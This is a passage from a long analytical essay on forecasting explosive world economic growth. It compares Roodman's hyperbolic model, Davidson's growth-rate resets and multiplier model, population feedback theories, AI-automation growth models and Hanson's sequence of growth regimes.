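Roodman reads the infinities as a sign that the model loses accuracy as growth becomes very fast, when factors it leaves out start to matter. Innovations take time to spread, for instance, and production needs energy. In a simulation without random shocks, he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity runs down. Output took off as before, then collapsed after the resources were used up. He concludes that an economy whose growth depends on its own size is unstable and could go up or down.

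### Sixteen years later after nineteen years

Roodman also fitted the model using only data up to 2000. This gave a B of 0.595 and a median explosion year of 2031. With data up to 2019, B fell to 0.552 and the median moved to 2047. The median date therefore moved back 16 years over a 19-year period, and was 28 years away in 2019, compared with 31 years away in 2000.

Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. That is not slow by ordinary standards, but the date slipped because the model had projected accelerating growth. The other long series that Roodman tried, by Brad DeLong, ends in 2000 and gives a median date of 2022, which has passed without an explosion. Passing a median is weak evidence by itself, since the forecast gave even odds of a later date, but both series gave dates that were too early.

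Sixteen years is twice the standard error of the 2047 estimate. But the comparison uses only two end points, and the two estimates share every observation up to 2000. It shows that the median is sensitive to two decades of moderate growth, not that the date slips at a steady rate.

### Misses in both directions

To check how well the model fits, Roodman calculated the distribution it predicts for each date from the previous observation, then noted the percentile where actual output fell. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and knowing one should not help predict the next.

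The percentiles from the preferred fit pass the first check because they are consistent with an even spread, although Roodman notes that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a problem. They fail the second check because they come in runs, climbing steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913 and falling steadily from 1960 onwards. A pattern this strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. With annual data after 1950, the model fails both checks.

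This first test uses constants fitted to the whole record, including the observations being tested. A stricter version fits the model only to earlier data. In Roodman's example, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the record up to 1700 implied. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years already included the earlier spurt. The four observations since 1990 are all at low percentiles.

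No single recent reading is strong evidence against the model. Starting from output in 2010, the preferred fit gives a median prediction of about 75% growth by 2019, and output actually grew by 37%. The model still gives a chance of more than one in five to growth that slow or slower, because its shocks are so large. At today's output, their standard deviation is about 10 percentage points of growth a year, whereas actual annual growth stayed between −0.7% and 5.8% from 1990 to 2019. The evidence against the model comes from the run of low readings and how little they vary.

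The single curve predicts growth that is too slow for the nineteenth century and too fast for six recent decades. A lower B might fit the recent decades better but would make the nineteenth century even harder to explain, and a higher B would do the reverse. The model's shocks cannot explain either run of errors, because they are independent from one moment to the next. If the record were made up of separate growth regimes, a curve fitted through the middle would leave runs like these.

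The low readings suggest that 2047 is too early if growth continues as it has since 1960. The high readings suggest that growth can speed up more abruptly than the model allows, which is a reason to give some probability to a regime switch. But all three high readings describe the same industrial revolution, so they provide little evidence about how often such a change happens, and the slow decades since 1960 provide none.

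### A forecast from the level of output

The model's only input about the present economy is the level of output. Two worlds that each produce $73.6 trillion get the same forecast, even if one is growing at 2% a year and the other at 8%. Slow growth can affect the date only by leaving output lower than it would otherwise have been and by slightly changing the estimated constants when the forecaster refits the model.

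With the constants from the 2019 fit, the level of output in 2000 would have given a median of about 2041. About ten of the sixteen years of slippage after 2000 therefore came from the new constants, and the other six came from output growing more slowly than those constants implied.

The second effect is easy to calculate because the expected wait is very nearly proportional to X. If output grows by 3% in a year, X falls by 1.6%, which shortens a 28-year wait by a little under half a year. But a year has passed, so the forecast date moves later by a little over half a year. Growth of about 7% would keep the date where it is. The next table shows the effect of seven years of 3% growth after 2019, with the constants held fixed.

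| | From 2019 | From 2026, after seven years at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Median year of explosion | 2047 | 2051 |
| Median wait | 28 years | 25 years |
| Chance of explosion by 2039 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Chance of explosion by 2060 | 96% | 93% |
| Chance in the next twenty years | 5% | 15% |

The early dates almost disappear, but the median moves by only four years. An explosion in the next twenty years has become more likely, even though growth was less than half of what the model predicted. This is because output is 23% higher than in 2019, and in this model a larger economy is always closer to exploding. The increase does not come from a regime switch.

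A forecast based on the level of world population alone would have missed the change in its growth after 1970. Population stayed above the 1960 curve for more than fifteen years after its growth rate had dropped below the rate the curve implied. For GWP, the fitted model implies growth of about 7% a year at the 2019 level of output, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. The forecast of 2047 therefore assumes that growth more than doubles immediately. Davidson removes this assumption by starting the model from the observed rate.

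## Resetting the model to the growth rate actually observed

A forecaster can keep the hyperbolic curve and correct only its starting growth rate. Davidson does this because growth has been below the curve for decades, which makes an immediate return to it implausible.

The model gives 7% growth for 2020, but recent growth was about 3.5% a year for the world and about 2% in frontier economies, the richest and most technologically advanced countries.

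An error of a few percentage points matters here because the growth rate must double 1.8 times to rise from 2% to 7%, and only another 1.8 times to reach 24%, which is within Cotra's range for transformative AI. A forecast that starts at 7% therefore assumes that the economy has already completed the first half of the doublings, which is also the slowest half.

### The time growth takes to reach 30%

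Without shocks or depreciation, the growth rate g is proportional to Y^B. A 1% rise in output then raises the growth rate by B% of itself. Output grows at rate g, so the growth rate grows at rate B × g, which gives

dg/dt = B × g²

The equation becomes simpler in terms of 1/g:

d(1/g)/dt = −(1/g²) × dg/dt = −B

So 1/g falls by B every year, however fast the economy is growing. Moving from a growth rate g0 to a higher rate g1 takes

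(1/B) × (1/g0 − 1/g1) years

For example, 1/g is 28.6 at 3.5% growth and 3.3 at 30%. With Roodman's B of 0.55, covering the difference of 25.2 takes 46 years. The whole climb from 2% looks like this:

| Growth rises | Years it takes |
|---|---|
| from 2% to 3.5% | 39 |
| from 3.5% to 7% | 26 |
| from 7% to 14% | 13 |
| from 14% to 30% | 7 |

Starting at 7% skips the first two rows, which account for 65 of the 85 years. The next table compares the rule's dates with the medians from Davidson's simulations.

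| Growth in 2020 | Wait for 30% growth | Date by the rule | Simulated median | Output by then, compared with 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20 years | 2040 | 2043 | 14 times |
| 3.5% | 46 years | 2066 | about 2075 | 50 times |
| 2% | 85 years | 2105 | about 2110 | 140 times |

The simulations include random shocks, which the rule leaves out, and their medians are three to nine years later. The rule still accounts for most of the delay.

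The date is also more sensitive to the starting rate when growth is slow. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point changes the wait by more than four years near 2%, compared with about four months near 7%. For 2025, the World Bank's figure of 2.9% gives a wait of 57 years and the IMF's 3.5% gives 46.

### Scaling the whole curve down

Davidson's simpler adjustment multiplies the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every step, so that 7% becomes 2%. This gives the median date of about 2110 for explosive growth. In another run, Davidson halved the growth rate throughout. Median growth for 2019 was then 3.55%, close to the average of the previous twenty years. Halving the rate delayed even the early dates for explosive growth by more than twenty years. The date with a 10% chance moved from 2034 to 2056, the median from 2043 to 2070, and the date with a 90% chance from 2065 to 2136.

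Scaling doesn't make the eventual acceleration more sudden. The growth rate is still proportional to Y^B, so 1/g still falls by 0.55 a year, and growth still takes 20 years to rise from 7% to 30%, whether it reaches 7% in 2020 or in 2085. The economy is just larger when this happens. The scaled forecast is smoother in one respect, because with the halved rate world growth takes 26 years to double from 3.5% to 7%, whereas the original assumed it would double immediately. Like the original, the scaled model assigns zero probability to a regime switch.

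If the forecaster resets the curve regularly, steady growth delays the date by one year every year. At 3.5% growth the wait is always 46 years. Christiano's list of doublings shows the effect over a longer period. Output grew by an average of 3.5% a year during the doubling that ended in 1960, which puts explosive growth in 2006. The faster doubling that ended in 1975 gives 2008, and the one that ended in 1995, again at 3.5%, gives 2041. (These dates use the B estimated from data up to 2019, which nobody had at the time.)

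The reset also keeps the assumption that growth will start to accelerate straight away. A forecaster who reset the curve to 3.5% in 1995 would have expected 6.5% growth by 2019, but the actual rate was 2.9%. A reset to 3.5% in 2020 gives about 4% in 2026, compared with the IMF's forecast of 3.1%. One low year is weak evidence against the curve, but the miss from 1995 to 2019 is stronger evidence. Resetting corrects the level of the growth rate but doesn't explain why the rate has failed to rise.

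### World growth or frontier growth

The choice between 3.5% and 2% moves the simulated median by 35 years. The model describes GWP, so world growth is the natural starting point. But part of world growth comes from poorer countries adopting technology that already exists elsewhere, which is a reason to use the frontier rate instead. Roodman describes this rapid catch-up growth as probably temporary, as it was in Japan, and thinks it reasonable to expect world growth to settle at 2.5% or less. Starting from 2.5% gives a wait of 67 years.

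However, the record used to estimate B also includes growth from countries catching up with one another, so combining that estimate with a frontier growth rate mixes different quantities. Starting at 2% also treats catch-up growth as if it had already ended. The date of about 2110 is therefore better used as a late estimate for this method than as a central one.

Both starting rates could overcorrect if the recent period has been unusually slow. Scaling makes the shortfall permanent, whereas Roodman's model ends it at once. Davidson thinks the right answer is between the two and sketches a model in which each period's random contribution to growth includes a fraction of the previous period's. He did not build it, but the noise-free rule can roughly approximate its result. If growth in 2020 was half of what the curve implied, and the percentage shortfall halves every twenty years, growth reaches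 30% after about 30 years, around 2050. It would take 20 years if the shortfall ended at once and 46 if it were permanent.

If the slow spell is temporary, the median date is earlier than on the scaled curve and growth accelerates faster, because it is recovering lost ground as well as following the curve upwards. But if falling birth rates caused the shortfall, as Davidson argues, it would not fade on its own.

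### The growth multiplier model

Davidson's other adjustment replaces the continuous curve with a series of periods, each with a constant growth rate. At the end of each period, the growth rate changes by a factor drawn at random from history, called a growth multiplier. The appendices to Davidson's 2021 report give the procedure. In the version where each period lasts until output has doubled, the steps are:

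1. Work backwards from 2019 to find when GWP was half as large, a quarter as large, and so on. This gives 16 dates, going back to 5000 BCE.
2. Calculate the average annual growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates.
3. Divide each growth rate by the one before it to get the multipliers. Growth from 2000 to 2019, for example, was 1.19 times as fast as growth from 1977 to 2000.
4. Draw a multiplier at random, with recent ones more likely, and apply it to the latest growth rate. If growth was 4% and the draw is 1.25, the next period has 5% growth.
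5. Calculate how long output takes to double at the new rate. At 5% this is ln 2 ÷ ln 1.05, or 14 years.
6. Add the drawn multiplier to the list and return to step 4.

Running this procedure many times gives a distribution of dates. Growth does not return to an underlying curve, so a slow period lowers the growth rate in every later period by the same proportion. Multipliers below 1 slow growth, and some runs never reach 30%.

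With Davidson's preferred settings and observed world growth as the starting point, the model gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 50% chance by 2093 and a 70% chance by 2200. In about 15% of runs, explosive growth never happens. When Davidson started the model from 2% growth instead, the median date was between 2120 and 2140, depending on the length of the periods.

### Choices that move the date

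Each period ends when output has grown by a factor r. There is no economic reason to set r at 2, and Davidson prefers 1.6. A large r hides short-term changes. With r = 2, the latest multiplier is 1.19, which means growth is speeding up, but a smaller r shows that growth was slower in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The arbitrary choice of r can therefore determine whether the most recent evidence looks like acceleration or a slowdown.

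Davidson distrusts results with r below 1.5, for two reasons. First, some neighbouring figures in the ancient data differ by a factor of 1.5, so the data contain no information about shorter periods. Second, short periods pick up business cycles, in which a rise in growth tends to be followed by a fall. The model draws its multipliers independently, so it can draw several rises in a row and exaggerate how far growth is likely to move.

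The forecaster must also decide how much less weight to give older multipliers. A discount rate of 0.9 multiplies the weight by 0.9 each time GWP halves going back in time. An observation from 1940 then has 73% of the weight of one from 2000, while one from 1820 has 53% and one from 3000 BCE has 23%. The table gives the median year of explosive growth for different settings.

| Discount rate | r = 2 | r = 1.6 | r = 1.3 | r = 1.1 |
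|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 2071 | 2084 | 2087 | 2073 |
| 0.9 | 2075 | 2093 | 2108 | 2098 |
| 0.8 | 2090 | 2130 | 2170 | 2141 |
| 0.7 | 2105 | 2274 | 3756 | 2228 |

Davidson rejects discount rates of 0.8 or lower because they give the last fifty years overwhelming weight in a much longer forecast. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the same process has driven growth throughout history. But anyone who believes the process changed in the last century or so has good reason to use a steep discount, and then the method hardly gives a usable date.

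Davidson also measures changes in the growth rate as ratios, and notes that measuring them in percentage points would put explosive growth much later. Growth rates were tiny for most of history, so even a doubling added only a fraction of a point. Davidson chose ratios because in Roodman's model each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by a constant factor.

Adding each drawn multiplier back to the list has less effect on the median. This step is meant to make a sixth period of slowing growth more likely once a simulated history has had five. Without it, the median moves from 2093 to 2090 and the 10% date from 2036 to 2038. The late dates change much more. The 70% date moves from 2200 to 2147, and the chance that explosive growth never happens falls from about 15% to zero.

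### Whether the multiplier model makes a jump more likely

The two adjustments give similar medians when the multiplier model uses no discount, but they differ in how likely they make an early explosion.

| Model | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's original | 2034 | 2043 | 2065 |
| Growth rate halved throughout | 2056 | 2070 | 2136 |
| Growth multiplier, preferred settings | 2036 | 2093 | never |

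The multiplier model's median is 50 years later than the original's, but its 10% date is only two years later, because a few large multipliers in a row can raise growth very quickly. If growth starts at 3.5% and r is 1.6, three successive draws of about 2.05 bring it to 30%. The two periods before the final rise last about seven years and three and a half years, so explosive growth begins after roughly ten years, when output is only 2.6 times its starting level. Ten years is half the old doubling time, so the change counts as a regime switch. The same rise takes 46 years on the noise-free scaled curve.

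Within the multiplier model, though, slow growth makes such a jump less likely and moves the median date later. The multipliers must raise growth by a factor of 8.6 to reach 30% from 3.5%, but by a factor of 15 to reach it from 2%. A slowdown also adds a multiplier below 1 to the list, where it has more weight than any older one.

If a forecaster switches from Roodman's model to the multiplier model after some slow decades, the median date moves half a century later, but the chance of explosive growth by the mid-2030s hardly falls. Most of the extra spread comes from the multiplier model's assumption that fast and slow spells persist. The long runs of misses in Roodman's model support that assumption. The slow decades are part of this evidence, so they give some indirect support to a wider range of dates, both earlier and later.

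However, they say little about how large an upward change could be, which depends on the older multipliers. When Davidson used only data from 1800 onwards, the 10% date moved from 2036 to 2059 and the median from 2093 to 2302. Much of the chance of an early jump therefore depends on whether changes in growth before 1800 are a good guide to what could happen now.

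## Explaining the slowdown by a broken feedback between output and population

Whether growth before 1800 is a good guide to the future depends on what made it speed up. One explanation is that a larger economy used to support more people, who came up with more ideas, which made the economy larger still. On this account, the loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If this is right, growth will stay slow until something takes the place of the missing people, and it could then speed up within a few years.

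### The loop from ideas to people

Michael Kremer built a simple version of the loop in 1993. Davidson presents it as two equations:

Y = A × P^α × W^(1−α)

dA/dt = c × P^λ × A^φ

Output Y depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land W. Technology improves faster when more people can have ideas. The exponent λ accounts for people duplicating one another's work, and φ describes how existing technology affects the search for new technology. A low φ means new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

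Kremer assumed that income per person stays at subsistence level, so population is proportional to output. The first equation then makes population proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and the growth rate of technology is proportional to

A^(λ/(1−α) − (1−φ))

Growth accelerates if this power is positive, which means that the extra people more than make up for the extra difficulty.

The feedback loop can be this strong because any number of people can use the same idea. That is why doubling technology and the other inputs more than doubled output in Roodman's example of reinvestment.

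Kremer also compared five regions that had no contact with one another after about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their order by population at the start matches their order by technology in 1500. A perfect match would happen by chance only 1 time in 120, but the regions also differed in other ways. For example, Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

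From about 1880, fertility in developed countries fell even though incomes were rising. Extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. In a 2001 model of this change by the economist Charles Jones, very poor people have more children as their income rises, but people who are already fairly rich have fewer, so growth first accelerates and then settles down.

The feedback loop could have broken around 1880 even though world growth didn't peak until 1964. Growth in income per person in the richest countries has been roughly constant since about 1900. World growth kept rising because poorer countries were catching up and their populations were still growing quickly.

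### Steady growth, then slower growth

Economists call models of this later period semi-endogenous. Research drives technology, but growth continues at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. The equation for technology is the same as Kremer's, with the number of researchers R in place of population. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = c × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

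For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, technology therefore settles at

g = λn ÷ (1−φ)

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated φ at −2.1 from 80 years of US data, assuming λ is 1. That makes 1−φ 3.1, so each time technology doubles, it takes 8.6 times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 4 ÷ 3.1, or 1.3%. Firms also add capital as technology improves. If capital earns 40% of income, this raises growth in income per person to a little over 2%, close to the actual rate in frontier economies.

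The number of researchers cannot keep growing like this. Population growth is slowing, and the fraction of people who do research cannot rise above one. Davidson cites an estimate that the rise in this fraction accounts for 58% of US growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Both sources of growth must eventually run out. The table shows how fast technology would grow if the number of researchers had been growing by 4% a year and then slowed.

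| Years later | Researchers still growing 4% a year | Slowed to 1% a year | Stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29% | 1.29% | 1.29% |
| 25 | 1.29% | 0.78% | 0.65% |
| 50 | 1.29% | 0.59% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 1.29% | 0.45% | 0.26% |

In the last column, 1/g rises by 3.1 every year. In Roodman's hyperbolic model it falls by 0.55 every year.

So a semi-endogenous model predicts slow growth, whereas anyone who fits a single hyperbolic curve has to treat it as an exception. Davidson gives about 75% probability to the semi-endogenous explanation of recent growth. He also cites a projection from such a model in which income per person grows by an average of only 0.45% a year to 2100.

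If population had kept rising with output in the twentieth century, growth would probably have kept accelerating, even though ideas became harder to find. The harder search for ideas is still a possible explanation for the slowdown, in place of falling fertility, because Jones's model fits the last 10,000 years best with φ at 0.5, far above the estimate of −2.1 for the twentieth century. But in Kremer's model, growth accelerates even with φ at −2.1 if land's share of output, 1−α, is below 32%. Kremer's high estimate of that share was a third, slightly above the threshold, but land matters much less in a modern economy, and Davidson uses a tenth in a similar calculation.

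### AI in place of the missing people

Davidson imagines that Google announces robots that can do any job for less than a human worker costs. The labour force would then consist of people and robots, and a company could enlarge it by buying more robots. More output would again lead to more workers, including more researchers.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates what happens if machines can do all the work. The estimate by Bloom and his co-authors implies that technology rises with the 0.32 power of everything invested in research. If machines and research each get a fixed share of investment, and output is proportional to technology times machines, then output rises with the 1.32 power of total investment. Doubling total investment multiplies output by 2.5, which leaves more to invest in the next round.

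This is hyperbolic growth, with the growth rate proportional to Y^0.24 if machines do not wear out. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 18%, whereas in Roodman's fit to history it raises the rate by almost half, so growth under the restored loop would accelerate more slowly than the historical curve. If growth were 10% a year when machines took over, the rate would take 27 years to reach 30%.

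A much faster change is possible if growth is already high when machines take over, and that depends on what an AI worker costs. In a second model by Erdil and Besiroglu, technology does not improve at all, but growth still exceeds 30% a year if building an AI system that does one person's work costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They put the cost at about $15,000, using hardware prices at the time and a rough estimate of the human brain's computing speed. At that cost, it is enough to save 20% of output, which is within the range of past saving rates in Western countries. At $60,000, the economy would have to save 53%. The cost estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

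In this second model, cheap AI workers would take the economy from about 3% growth to over 30% without a long period of gradual acceleration in between. Growth statistics from before this regime switch would give little sign of it.

In another of Davidson's models, capital and labour both contribute to production and research. Growth is steady while capital's share of income stays below 75% and accelerates above that threshold. The share is about 40% and rose by only 5% in twenty years, so at that pace it would take more than a century to reach the threshold. Davidson gives the threshold limited weight because it disappears in more general models where the key question is how easily machines can replace people.

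### Two forecasts in place of one

The forecast now depends on when AI can replace human workers and how fast the economy grows afterwards. Davidson puts the probability that AI can replace human workers this century at more than 30%, and the probability of explosive growth this century if it does at more than a third. Multiplying these gives more than 10%, and his overall estimate is about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, so their median date is around the end of the century. Davidson's estimate implies a median after 2100, or no median if the probability never reaches 50%.

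Slow GWP growth provides little evidence about either part. Without such AI, growth would be slow whether the AI was ten years away or seventy. For a forecaster who already accepts this account, another slow decade hardly changes the median date or the chance of a regime switch. The date depends on progress in AI, and a decade with little of it would be a reason to forecast a later date even if GWP had grown quickly.

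A forecaster who adopts this account after relying on Roodman's curve makes a larger revision. The median moves from 2047 to whatever the AI forecast implies, which could be earlier or later. Most of the chance of explosive growth now depends on a fairly sudden change. Decades of slow growth justify part of this revision, since they are more likely if the feedback loop is broken than if it is intact. Estimating the chance that AI will restore the loop requires separate evidence.

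Davidson similarly concludes that models like Roodman's are unreliable until AI can replace human workers, so they cannot forecast when that will happen.

The economic data can still make the earliest dates less likely. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for early signs of explosive growth in US data up to 2014, including changes in wages, productivity and capital's share of income. Five suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth, and the other two suggested a date around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability that explosive growth would occur by 2040, but he hardly changed it for 2050–2100.

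### How well the historical record fits

Roodman's more detailed model has a parameter φA that is similar to φ. The values of the two parameters are not directly comparable, because his model treats output, not people, as the input to research. With capital's share at 40%, growth without the population loop is steady only if φA is below −0.67. With the loop, growth accelerates as long as φA is above −9.

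| Data used | φA | With the population loop | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World since 10,000 BCE | 0.2 | accelerates | accelerates |
| World since 1000 CE | −1.3 | accelerates | steady |
| US research, from Bloom and co-authors | −3 | accelerates | steady |

The explanation fails if the full record is used, because growth should then have kept accelerating after fertility fell. It works if the data start in 1000 CE, but choosing that date because it gives the right answer would be circular. The US research data support the explanation better because they measure research directly. Davidson suggests that the estimate from the full record is too high because it includes one-off changes, such as better institutions for research and business.

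The ancient figures may be too poor to settle the matter. Davidson thinks they are uncertain enough that growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He finds that there is very little support for hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution and that the best-grounded data count weakly against it. He also suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates innovation's role in early growth.

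In a reply to Garfinkel, Christiano agreed that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration between that year and 1500. But he thought this mostly left people with their prior views. He considered continuous acceleration simpler than a series of separate exponentials, and a better fit to the more reliable data since 1500. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with the feedback loop between output and population.

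*A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) estimates that population in northern South America grew by 0.8% a century for over nine thousand years, then by 11% a century from around 1600 BCE, about 13 times as fast. This looks more like a regime switch than smooth acceleration, but the fitted model allowed only two constant rates with one change between them, so it would have found a step even in a smooth curve. The estimate also covers only one region, which is weak evidence about the world.

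If Garfinkel is right, the feedback loop loses its best historical precedent. Models of the modern economy also support the case for AI-driven growth. In these models, growth accelerates once machines can replace workers, regardless of what happened in ancient times. But this support is theoretical, because nobody has seen a modern economy in that condition.

### Tasks that still need people

People have automated a great deal of work in factories and offices since 1900, but growth has not accelerated. Davidson uses the example of making a cheese sandwich to explain why. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person has to put them together, the number of sandwiches depends on how fast the person works. Similarly, as machines made food cheap, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, so further progress in farming did less for the economy as a whole.

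Philippe Aghion and his co-authors built a growth model on this idea in 2017. In the model, every task is essential, so a few tasks that are hard to automate eventually limit the growth of the whole economy. Growth could still be explosive for a while before then. The next table gives an example in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), machines do the automated tasks in unlimited amounts, and people do the rest as productively as before.

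| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum rise in output | Years of 30% growth to get there | Maximum if all workers move to these tasks | Years of 30% growth to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.6 | 4 times | 5.3 |
| 20% | 5 times | 6.1 | 25 times | 12.3 |
| 10% | 10 times | 8.8 | 100 times | 17.6 |

Explosive growth could last six to twelve years even with a fifth of tasks left to people. This bottleneck limits how long it can last, but prevents it altogether only if automation is too slow or the share of tasks left to people is large.

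Some tasks may stay with people because customers want a human carer or priest. Davidson doubts that this would stop explosive growth everywhere, since a single group without the preference could grow much faster than the rest. Regulation, scarce materials and slow physical experiments could also limit growth. Davidson gives less than a 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but calls the arguments on both sides speculative. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could limit growth, although this would generally require lasting global coordination.

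Slow growth despite a century of automation is consistent with both sides of this argument. It could mean that some essential task will always need people, or that partial automation does little for growth until machines can do nearly everything.

### How strong the restored loop would be

Much of the recent work concerns a smaller loop in which AI improves AI. Once AI systems can do all AI research, better software lets a company run more of them on the same computers. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, the usual test is whether software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. The ratio of these two growth rates is g/n from the semi-endogenous model, and the loop accelerates if it is above 1.

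For the US economy as a whole, the ratio is only 0.32, so automating research alone would not be enough. Computing looks more promising, as Davidson cites φ values of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, which give ratios of 5 and almost 7 if λ is 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that the ratio for AI software is probably above 1, and concludes that fully automated AI development could produce far better systems within months.

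These ratios may be too high, because the Forethought estimate measures research effort by the number of human researchers. Research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on either could slow progress. If growth in computing power produced some of the past gains, extra researchers alone would achieve less than the ratio suggests. Many AI researchers working at once may also duplicate one another's work, which would lower λ.

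Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop only about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. The chance is about 65% for a loop through better chip designs and 80% for one through making more chips. These figures are the researchers' judgements. The loops would also reinforce one another.

Combining feedback loops lowers the amount of automation needed for explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one helps the others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.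 Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

Six years is far shorter than the 27 years in the earlier calculation because that calculation applied the whole economy's low return on research everywhere, including to AI research, whereas the simulation follows recent trends in AI progress. How sudden a forecaster expects the change to be therefore depends heavily on whether they think those trends would continue after AI took over the research.

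The form of the equations also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard models measure research by a single quantity, which does not distinguish doing the same tasks more efficiently from becoming able to do new ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) objects that diminishing returns alone can never stop progress in these models because of the power law they use. It also considers a minimum time for building each new generation of AI. With that limit, growth would accelerate for a while and then settle into a new regime of much faster exponential growth, rather than heading to infinity.

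None of this has shown up in world growth so far. That is evidence against a strong loop already operating across the whole economy, but we can infer little from it about how strong the loop would be once AI could replace most workers. A productivity gain from AI tools wouldn't settle that question, because it could raise output once without making it possible to turn extra output into more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, including feedback from the wider economy, as future work.

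## Counting the wait for the next growth regime in doublings

Nobody has yet measured whether AI could restore the feedback loop across a whole economy. A cruder way to forecast a regime switch is to look at how long earlier growth regimes lasted. Hunting lasted about two million years and farming only several thousand, but output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven and a half times under farming, so doublings look like a better unit than years for measuring the wait.

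When the wait for the next growth regime is counted in doublings, slow growth postpones that regime because each doubling takes longer. Whether the chance of a switch rises or falls from one doubling to the next depends on an assumption that can hardly be tested with only two past regimes.

### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) is the main attempt to model history this way. It uses 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BCE. Most of them are population estimates, which can stand in for output because people lived close to subsistence for most of history. Hanson therefore measures output by how many people it could support at subsistence level.

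The simplest version of the model adds several exponential curves. Each new curve starts tiny but grows faster than the older ones, so it eventually makes up most of the total. This version needs four curves to fit the data. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious meaning and seems only to smooth the switch from farming to industry.

Hanson prefers a version with three curves, which combines an older sector x and a newer sector y as

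output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. When a is large, output follows the larger sector and the switch is sharp, while a value close to zero makes the switch gradual. Hanson chose the curves and the values of a that minimise the squared errors in the logarithm of output.

| Regime | Doubling time | Speed compared with the regime before | Began to dominate | Doublings of output |
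|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 150 times | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 250 times | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 140 times | 2020 | over 9.2 by 2000 |

The regime before hunting is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. The fitted a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

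The fit's date of 2020 for industry does not imply that agriculture was still producing more than industry in 2000, which the programmer Hal Finney (2000) questioned in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. The fit does not combine the two sectors by adding their outputs. With a at 0.094, two equal sectors together produce 2^(1/0.094), or about 1,600, times the output of either one alone. By 2000, output was already nearly 600 times what farming would have produced by itself, which gives the 9.2 doublings.

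The overall growth rate in this model is a weighted average of the two sectors' rates. Industry's weight rises from 10% in about 1806 to 90% in about 2234, so under this fit the present is halfway through a switch that takes more than four centuries.

The preferred fit has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison is unfair to the hyperbola, which has far fewer adjustable numbers than the regime model's eight. Hanson also tested the regime model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it predicted that industry would dominate in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, so Hanson considers the model's growth rates more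 reliable than its dates.

Britain's economic history is hard to reconcile with a clean switch between growth regimes. Its economy grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, then by about 2% until the early 1900s. At the earlier rate, output doubles in a little over a century, compared with 909 years in the farming regime. The later rate is still far below the one the industrial regime eventually reached. Ege Erdil, who favours separate regimes, accepted that these figures are some evidence for a smoother account.

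### Growth since 2000 has been too slow for the preferred fit

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year. The preferred fit approaches that rate gradually, even if no new regime arrives. It implies growth of 5.1% in 2000, 5.8% in 2025, 8% in 2100 and 10% in 2200.

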